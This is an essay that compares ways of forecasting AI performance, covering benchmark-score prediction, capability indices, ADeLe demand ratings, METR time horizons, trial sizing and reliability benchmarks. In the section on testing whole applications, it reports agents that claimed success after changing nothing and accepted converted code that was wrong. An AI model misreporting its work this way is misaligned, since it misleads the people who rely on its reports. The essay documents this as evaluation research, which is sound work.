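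Epoch AI goes further than BenchPress and describes each model with one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method uses results from models that have taken several of the same benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder, and it gives models more credit for doing well on those. It can therefore compare old and new models that have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that one number can't fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Even so, the number predicts benchmark scores well.

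A few benchmark scores can predict the rest because benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks rank models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test. Similarly, BenchPress's accuracy in predicting scores on a benchmark did not clearly change when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in that category.

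Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines differences between models that a single number doesn't capture. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first weighted sum accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

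The next component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weak in vision and mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Like the second pattern in BenchPress, it suggests that models differ in what they are good at as well as in overall ability.

### Why the shares of variance differ

Psychologists have done this kind of analysis on people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

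Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, summarises two early studies of language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) used three factors to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for most of the variation among 156 models.

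Recent estimates of how much the main component or factor explains range from about half to 90%:

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 on | about 50% |

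These figures are compatible because they describe different tables. How much benchmarks agree depends heavily on the range of models in the table. If a table includes both GPT-2, from 2019, and a model from 2025, almost any benchmark will rank the newer one higher, so the benchmarks will appear to agree. Among models released within a few months of each other, benchmarks may disagree much more.

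*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, which lowered the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so that drop is weak evidence.

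Small tables also raise the share of variance that the first few components explain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated this share from parts of their table with no missing scores, and the part with the most benchmarks had only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so a couple of components would account for much of the variance even if the scores were random.

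The number of benchmarks has a smaller effect on the main component's share of the variance. If *p* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, that share is (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p*. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for 40.

Researchers also differ in how they handle missing scores and which variance they count. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases, while Zhu kept only configurations with all 12 scores. In Zhu's table, the share is 79.4% of all variance but 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks have in common.

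Even if general capability explains most of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark, forecasts of those scores may be imprecise. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and general capability explains 80% of their variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 15, or about 6.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median miss is about 4.5 points, close to BenchPress's. If general capability explains only half the variance, the median miss is about 7.2 points.

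Testing predictions directly is more informative. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one when using linear methods, which predicted best, but worse when using methods based on decision trees. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

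Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 open models and also found more than one factor: a general factor that rises with model size, and a smaller factor specific to each benchmark. Some kinds of training that improved instruction-following were associated with worse results on the part specific to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They then re-ranked the models by the general factor, after allowing for noise from sources such as who had submitted each model. About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the original top 1% stayed there, so general capability can separate strong models from weak ones without showing which of the strongest is best.

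### How jagged models can have predictable scores

A few numbers can nearly reproduce a whole table of scores even if AI ability is as jagged as the previous view assumes. Such a low-rank table shows that models resemble one another, but they can all still be very unlike people. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| | Visual puzzles | Graduate physics |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% |
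| Model B | 30% | 70% |
| Model C | 40% | 80% |
| Typical person | 90% | 20% |

All three models score 40 points higher in physics than on the puzzles, so if a fourth model gets 35% on the puzzles, a forecaster will predict 75% in physics. One score per model is enough to predict the other. Yet all these models are jagged by human standards. The same rule would give the typical person, who gets 90% on the puzzles, 130% in physics.

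Real scores show a similar contrast. People without special training do well on many abstract visual puzzles but no better than guessing on graduate science questions, and many models do the opposite. A single index therefore cannot rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

A 2026 four-axis extension of the Epoch index deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, one for each ability. The method multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty, and converts the total into an expected score with an S-shaped curve. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests.

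On the science axis, the best models score above every group of people, including committees of experts, but human experts are still ahead on the puzzle axis. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the field scored 81.2%, and skilled people from outside it scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

The exact positions on these axes are uncertain. Only 6% of the table contains scores, and the method needed extra assumptions to produce an answer, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed the average person on puzzles in those six runs, but not in the other four. In all ten runs, models lead in science and experts lead on puzzles.

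This partly answers the argument that jaggedness makes performance unpredictable, because a forecaster can expect a new model to resemble earlier models rather than people. If the earlier models were all strong in physics and weak on puzzles, the next one probably will be too, though neither pattern has to last.

The answer applies only to benchmark averages, which can be predictable even when single results are not. For example, Llama-2 answered one football question correctly and an almost identical one incorrectly.

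BenchPress also needs other models' results on the benchmark it is predicting. No public table includes results on a firm's own invoices, so the firm would first have to test several other models on them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how much such results help on 23 well-covered benchmarks. With scores from five other models, the median error was 5.8 points, and the ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time were typically 32 points wide. With scores from 20 other models, the error was 4.7 points and the ranges were still 23 points wide, so a firm would do better to test the model it wants to use than to test 20 others on its invoices.

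## The view that a task's demands predict success or failure

BenchPress can forecast a model's score on a firm's invoices only after several other models have been tested on them. Zhou and colleagues use a method that doesn't need other models' results. They rate how much reasoning, knowledge, attention and so on each instance demands, measure how much of each a given system can handle, and compare the two to explain where the system succeeds and fails. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the idea to the high jump. Hearing that an athlete cleared 85% of their attempts tells us little unless we know how high the bars were, but if we know the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three.

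The method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It predicts performance on individual instances well when they resemble its training examples, but less well on unfamiliar benchmarks. The drop in accuracy is largest for models that reason at length before answering, which now include the leading models.

### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have a high volume. The arithmetic is no harder than in one sum, but there are ten chances to make a mistake. Atypicality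 is low for questions that a model may have memorised from books or the internet.

Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and gives a description and three sample questions for every level. At level 2, a sample of 100 people should be enough to be at least 95% sure that one of them can answer. Each further level is meant to need ten times as many people, so level 3 takes 1,000. A question about enlarging a small picture in proportion is at level 2 for mathematical knowledge, and an olympiad-style problem about polynomials and perfect squares is at level 5 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

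Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 demand levels. Five people also rated a sample and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it might have underrated the demands of questions it would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked this in the supplement to the *Nature* version. The gap between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones had an average correlation of only −0.06 with GPT-4o's failures, although correlations on individual rubrics ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater gave almost the same predictions.

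### Measuring the model

The next step is to run a model on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the demand level, one rubric at a time. A question counts towards level 3 in natural science only if no other demand on it is higher than 3. Otherwise a model might fail the question because the logic was too hard, and the failure would look like ignorance of science.

Zhou and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to these success rates and define a model's ability as the demand level at which the curve passes through 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

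A model's ability, unlike its benchmark score, depends little on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the researchers had repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The paper illustrates the comparison of abilities and demands with an imaginary system that has only four abilities:

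| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Instance's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail because it falls two levels short on the second ability, even though it has more than enough of the three other abilities. This shortfall also explains what would help. Improving the second ability or finding an easier version of the task would help, but improving the third ability would not.

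It is harder to turn the four differences into one probability. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that first converts each difference into a chance of success:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand))

In the example this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, which the formula then averages. The ordinary average is 67%, which would be a forecast of success. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, gives more weight to the low one but still comes to 52%. Both averages let spare ability in one area make up for a shortage in another, and with 18 abilities a single shortage counts for even less. On the real questions, the best version of the formula ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by about 11 points on average.

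The assessor trained for the main forecasts was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits the questions by their demand ratings, for instance into those above and below level 3 in logic, and records how often the model succeeded in each group. The forest then averages the trees' estimates. It can learn that one excessive demand is enough to make the model fail an otherwise easy question.

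The forest takes only the 19 ratings as input, not the ability levels, and learns from the model's record of right and wrong answers. The ability profile explains results, but the accuracy figures below measure the forest's predictions, so they are not evidence that comparing profiles by eye works equally well.

### Results on 15 models

The researchers built a forest for each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They tested each forest on held-out questions from familiar tasks, then on entirely new tasks, and then on entirely new benchmarks. For comparison, they trained one assessor on the average of the word embeddings in each question and fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict success from the full text. In the *Nature* version, they added a forest whose only input was GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The figures are average AUROCs, weighted toward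 the more accurate models.

| Test questions | 19 ratings | One difficulty rating | Word meanings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicted as well as the forest trained on the ratings, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. On unseen benchmarks, the assessor based on word meanings did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned which wordings went with which benchmark. The forest did better there, and its predicted probabilities stayed close to the actual success rates, with average calibration error rising from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04.

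The averages conceal a large difference between kinds of model:

| Model | Questions right | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The last three are reasoning models. Of the six reasoning models in the study, five lost 0.13 or 0.14 between familiar tasks and unseen benchmarks. The other nine models lost between 0.03 and 0.09.

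To illustrate that loss, suppose an office uses o1 but gives a person the 20% of jobs with the lowest forecast chances of success. Assume that o1 would get 84% of all the jobs right, and that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. By a rough calculation, the error rate on the jobs left to o1 would fall from 16% to about 8% with an AUROC of 0.85, but only to about 12% with an AUROC of 0.71.

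Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to gaps in their data. Some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, combine demands in ways that are rare in the others, so a forest trained without them has little basis for its predictions. There are also too few questions that the best models get wrong, since these models still succeed fairly often at level 5. Zhou and colleagues expect that a wider and harder set of questions would make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, which is plausible but which they have not yet shown.

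### How much the 18 rubrics add

The column for one difficulty rating, GPT-4o's overall impression of how hard a task is, suggests that the rubrics shouldn't get too much credit. They score about 0.11 higher than that rating on familiar and unseen tasks, and 0.05 higher on unseen benchmarks. The single rating did slightly better than the rubrics for two of the reasoning models, the 14B and 32B versions of distilled DeepSeek-R1.

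Much of the forecast also comes from the form of the questions. A random forest given only the ratings for volume, atypicality and unguessability, which don't measure the ability or knowledge required, still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unseen benchmarks. Those ratings would help less in forecasting performance on invoices, which have no answer options to guess from and vary little in length.

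A forecaster can also get a high AUROC on a mixed set of tasks just by telling easy kinds of task from hard ones. The forecaster who knew only Patchy's success rate for each type of job had an AUROC of 0.86 but couldn't tell apart any two jobs of the same type, which is what the firm with thousands of similar invoices needs to do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two phrasings of the same question would usually get the same ratings even if a model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly, as Llama-2 did with the football questions.

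### The publicised 88%

*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The 15 models are the same as in the preprint, and the main results barely changed. The average AUROCs are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, compared with 0.839, 0.810 and 0.747 in the preprint.

Most readers will have seen a different figure. Microsoft's blog post about the preprint, *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, claimed "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and its post about the *Nature* version, *ADeLe*, repeated the figure. Both posts present it as a result on unfamiliar tasks.

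The number is almost certainly GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.826 and the average for all models is 0.747. AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks successes above failures, whereas accuracy is the share of questions on which it correctly predicts success or failure. Accuracy can be high without any skill, since predicting success for every question would be 84% accurate for o1 but have an AUROC of 0.5.

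### The case against factor analysis

The ADeLe Team argue that ratings are a better foundation than statistical factors extracted from benchmark scores. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model can read English, or none can plan a week's work, that ability explains none of the variation in scores and doesn't appear as a factor. People differ in much the same ways from one generation to the next, but the abilities in which models differ change with each new generation. The team think this is one reason Burnell and colleagues found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found one. The other reason they give is that neither study used a broad enough set of benchmarks.

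This is a sound objection to treating the factors as a list of what models can do, but it matters less for forecasting scores. BenchPress's predictions don't depend on its numbers corresponding to real abilities, and it predicted new models' scores reasonably well as long as those models resembled recent ones.

The team also think it is inconsistent to call models jagged while saying they have only one to three underlying capabilities. That argument fails if "jagged" means uneven compared with people, because models can all differ from people in the same way.

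Zhou and colleagues calculate each model's ability scores from that model's results alone, so a new release does not change the scores of older models. They also tried training a single forest on the results of all 15 models, and it predicted no better than separate ones. But the ability scores still depend partly on the test. The questions on which one demand is highest also have a mix of other demands, and that mix depends on which benchmarks the researchers collected, as they acknowledge.

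### Weaknesses of the ratings

Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 dimensions by hand, mainly from psychology. These predicted success better than Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to classify learning goals, which gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. But no theory guarantees that dimensions borrowed largely from the study of people and animals cover the ways an AI system can fail. The most useful dimensions also differed between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important rating for Llama models but was not among the ten most important for the distilled DeepSeek models. On unseen tasks and benchmarks, forecasts stopped improving once they used about eight of the ratings.

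Some dimensions have hardly been tested. Most benchmarks were at level 0 for spatial reasoning and for understanding other minds, and the curves for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 questions. The ratings also apply only to text, so they don't cover the difficulty of reading a smudged total on a scanned invoice.

The shortage of very hard questions also limits the ability levels. The rubrics stop at 5+, but the researchers give some models abilities of 6 or 7 by assuming that every curve reaches zero at level 20 and extending the curves on that basis. They propose a second rubric that would divide 5+ into levels up to 10.

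The age of the models tested is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a system now. The strongest, o1, dates from 2024, and the team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version of ADeLe in March 2025. Today's leading systems reason at length, as o1 does, so the AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73 for the larger reasoning models on unseen benchmarks are a better guide to them than the headline average of 0.84. Newer systems would also get more of these questions right, leaving fewer failures to learn from.

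Even so, the ratings can prevent mistakes in reading benchmark scores. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The easy half is mostly at level 3 in logic and mathematics, while the hard half has far more problems at level 4. The model's ability lies between those levels, so a forecaster should expect a steep drop. Without the ratings, someone who looked at each score separately could draw opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

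### Time as the only demand

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes the same approach with a single demand, the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and then ran AI models on them. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is therefore an ability in ADeLe's sense, and the ADeLe Team note that METR's measure closely resembles their volume rating.

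The chance that a model with horizon *h* succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

The difference between the two logarithms is the number of times *t* must double to reach *h*. The slope β, which METR fits to each model's results, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the longest time horizon of any public model was 27 hours in November 2026, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

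Suppose the 27-hour model has a slope of 0.7. A task that takes a person 6¾ hours is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or 80%. For a 54-hour task, one doubling longer than the horizon, it is 33%. An office that needs 99% success would have to keep to tasks of about 17 minutes or less, so a long horizon doesn't mean the model can be left to do a day's work unsupervised.

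The forecast also depends on the accuracy of the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. In the example, a shift of that size would put the chance of success on the 6¾-hour task anywhere from 64% to 90%. The method is therefore better for measuring how fast models improve than for forecasting one model's result on one task.

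A forecast based on time alone is also the same for every task of the same length. A day of debugging and a day of reconciling accounts would both get 80%, even if the model were excellent at one and poor at the other. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the forecast for the accounts is less trustworthy. Actual work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work.

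### Forecasts from a description of the work

All these methods need instances of a task to rate or time, but a firm that is still considering a project may have only a description of it. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models written descriptions of a test and of the planned set-up, with no sample questions or results, and asked them to predict the score. The predictions were informative, but even those in which the models were most confident missed by about nine or ten points on average, around twice BenchPress's typical error. That accuracy may be enough to tell a project with a likely score of 50% from one nearer 80%, and so to decide whether a trial is worth paying for.

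Prunty and colleagues think experts are bad at predicting what an AI system can do but good at describing what their jobs require, and that jobs change more slowly than AI. Ideally they would have rated samples of real work with ADeLe-style rubrics, but most jobs have no such samples, and employees can't be expected to rate every instance themselves. So they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each of 18 capabilities was for their activities. This new set of capabilities puts more emphasis on memory, managing attention and dealing with people. The researchers measured the same capabilities in six AI systems, using benchmark questions with rated demands. They combined these measurements with the employees' ratings to score how well each system suits each activity.

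Weighting abilities by importance weakens the forecast because importance doesn't measure the level of ability a task demands. Suppose a job depends equally on attention and writing, but needs attention at level 4 and writing only at level 1. One system has attention 2 and writing 5, and another has attention 4 and writing 2. The first has the higher weighted average, 3.5 against 3, but will usually fail at the job because its attention is too low. Prunty and colleagues state that their scores do not test whether a system meets a threshold.

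Prunty and colleagues also found that the activities needed much the same core of capabilities, and that the AI systems had broadly similar profiles, with larger differences between capabilities than between model families. These similarities suggest that it will be hard to use the scores to tell a good match from a bad one. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores as an employer might use an aptitude test, to decide which uses of AI to try first, and still expect each use to go through a trial.

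## The view that only trials on the task itself will do

People who trust only trials would skip the scores that Prunty and colleagues calculate. To find out how often a system will enter a firm's invoices correctly, they would give it a random sample of those invoices, in the harness the firm will use, and count the mistakes.

This view appeals mainly because a trial requires fewer assumptions. BenchPress depends on scores on different benchmarks remaining correlated, and ADeLe depends on its ratings capturing whatever makes an instance hard. A random sample of the firm's invoices contains smudged totals and odd layouts in about the proportions the system will encounter, even if nobody has thought to rate them.

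A small trial can also be about as accurate as a forecast from benchmarks. BenchPress's median error is 4.6 points. If a system's true success rate is 90%, a trial on 20 random invoices has a median error of about 5 points, and a trial on 100 has a median error of about 2 points.

### Testing the whole application

A trial with the wrong harness can be badly misleading. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A firm that builds its own harness can't assume it will get either score.

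Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, describe a method for testing models inside complete applications. They work at the software company EPAM Systems, and they assume that a team has already used public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist. The method has eight steps:

1. Define the data, the settings, the scoring and the qualities to measure.
2. Package the application so that different models can run in it, and check that it works.
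3. Fix the plan of runs before starting.
4. Run the models and record the results and costs.
5. Look for faults, first in the test and then in the system.
6. Compare only results produced under the same conditions.
7. Rule out models that miss a hard requirement, then weigh the others on quality and cost.
8. Publish the results and watch for changes.

Several of the precautions came from mistakes the team had made in earlier tests. For example, the team includes a sham agent that does nothing, because if it scores well, the scoring must be faulty. If a service goes down during a run, the team records no result instead of a failure.

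They tried the method on three applications. One converts databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, another answers questions from technical documentation, and the third is an agent that handles support work arriving through email and other office software.

The results varied a lot with the set-up. In a test of how well models classified users' requests, the same rewrite of the instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and made no difference in a third. In the support application, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent framework, the software that organises the agent's work. The average number of changes the agent actually made per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models and from 0.4 to 0.7 across frameworks. A buyer might expect the opposite from the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and Grynets and colleagues don't claim that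 their finding holds generally.

How a team scores a trial can matter as much as the harness. Grynets and colleagues rank checks by the errors they can reveal. The weakest evidence is the system's own report of success. When the support agent had changed nothing, 55% of runs in one set-up still ended with a claim of success, while none did in another. Stronger checks inspect the output, run it, or compare it with a reference answer. For database conversion, the strongest check compares the converted code's behaviour with the original database's, because the code may install without an error and still calculate the wrong totals.

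They applied this strongest check to 216 units of converted code and found 108 demonstrably correct. The conversion agent had accepted 114 units, but 25 of those were wrong or impossible to verify. A firm that relied on the agent's verdicts would have overestimated how much of the accepted code it could trust, even after a trial on its real task in its real harness.

These figures come from one company's applications, and Grynets and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons rest on small samples or single runs. The figures are good evidence that results can change with the set-up, but they are not a reliable guide to what another firm would find.

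### How many trials a firm needs

Suppose the system enters 90 of 100 randomly chosen invoices correctly. The usual margin of error for a success rate *p* measured in *n* trials is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. If the firm repeated the trial many times with fresh invoices, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

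The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. The firm would need 400 invoices for a margin of 3 points and about 3,500 for a margin of 1 point. To tell whether a rewritten prompt had really improved accuracy by 4.6 points, it would need to try each version on a separate set of about 330 invoices, assuming success rates near 90%.

The formula is useless when nothing goes wrong. If all 100 invoices come out right, it gives a margin of zero, as if the trial had proved the system perfect. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could easily have produced a clean result. With a failure rate *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

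*f* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *f* is close to −*f* when *f* is small. A clean run of 100 trials therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 supports only "under 1%", which for a firm with 10,000 invoices a month could still mean almost 100 errors. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To support "under 0.1%", the firm would need 3,000 trials without a failure.

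Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. If all 300 invoices come from one supplier, the result is little guide to performance on invoices from other suppliers. If the system always gives the same result for the same invoice, running 100 invoices three times each provides no more information than running them once, and the limit is still 3%.

Estimating a success rate for each type of job also takes more trials than estimating an overall rate. If an office gives Patchy 100 jobs divided equally among six types, only about 17 will involve time zones. If Patchy's true success rate on those jobs is 20%, the margin of error is about 19 points. That is enough to show that Patchy is bad at them, but so few trials couldn't reliably distinguish a type with a 90% success rate from one with 95%.

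Choosing the winner of a trial introduces another error, because the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose ten systems all have a true success rate of 90%, and the firm tries each on 100 invoices. The best will typically get about 94 right through luck alone. A fresh trial of the winner would give a fairer estimate of its success rate.

### Humanity's First Exam

A success rate from one attempt per job doesn't show whether the system would succeed again on the same job or on a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The benchmark contains 544 easy prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's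 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In one public prompt, the system sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or code. They scored the answers in several ways:

| Measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right |
| pass@4 | At least one of four attempts at a prompt is right |
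| pass⁴ | All four attempts at a prompt are right |
| family pass@4 | The model solves the family at least once |
| family pass⁴ | All 16 answers are right: four attempts at each of the four prompts |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All 18 did worse on family pass⁴ than on family pass@4, by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

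The top models' errors clustered in certain prompts or families, and the models got most of the others right every time. A family requires 16 right answers. If a model got 97% of answers right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), far below the actual 85.8%. The actual score is close to the 88.5% expected for four independent answers in a row (0.97⁴), but that calculation leaves out the other 12 answers in each family.

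The 88.5% figure matches one extreme kind of clustering, in which a model always fails 3% of the prompts, never fails the rest, and the bad prompts are scattered at random across families. A family then passes if it contains no bad prompts, which happens 88.5% of the time. But the same score could come from prompts that the model fails only half the time and that tend to belong to the same families, so the pattern can't be determined from these averages. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single attempts right, the same calculation gives 91.5%. Its actual score was 92.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 136 families.

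For a firm running a trial, clustered errors are easier to deal with than scattered ones. If the firm runs each invoice several times and tries a few altered copies, it can find the kinds of invoice that cause errors and send them to a person.

Models fail more often on this exam than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because of how the prompts were selected. Kelly and colleagues wanted failures that would look absurd, and they kept an original prompt only if at least one of five leading or fast models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The questions were not trivial for people either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models.

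Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or paths in a picture accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols, so a firm that scans its invoices can't count on longer reasoning to correct misread totals.

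Small error rates also add up in longer jobs. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy may fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, failure becomes more likely than success once a task has 23 steps, provided the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. The exam has only single questions and no tools, so it can't measure how often agents notice and fix their mistakes. A trial of the complete job would include those fixes.

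### From a small test to rare failures

A developer whose model receives billions of queries a day can't use the 3/*n* rule to exclude a one-in-a-billion failure, since that would take three billion trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each trial, using the fact that a language model's answers to the same query vary. An ordinary test may record two queries as passes because both got safe answers, even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer and the other has a one-in-a-hundred chance.

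Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in a test and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows. For each row of the invented example below, about one query in *n* has an elicitation probability at least as high as the one listed.

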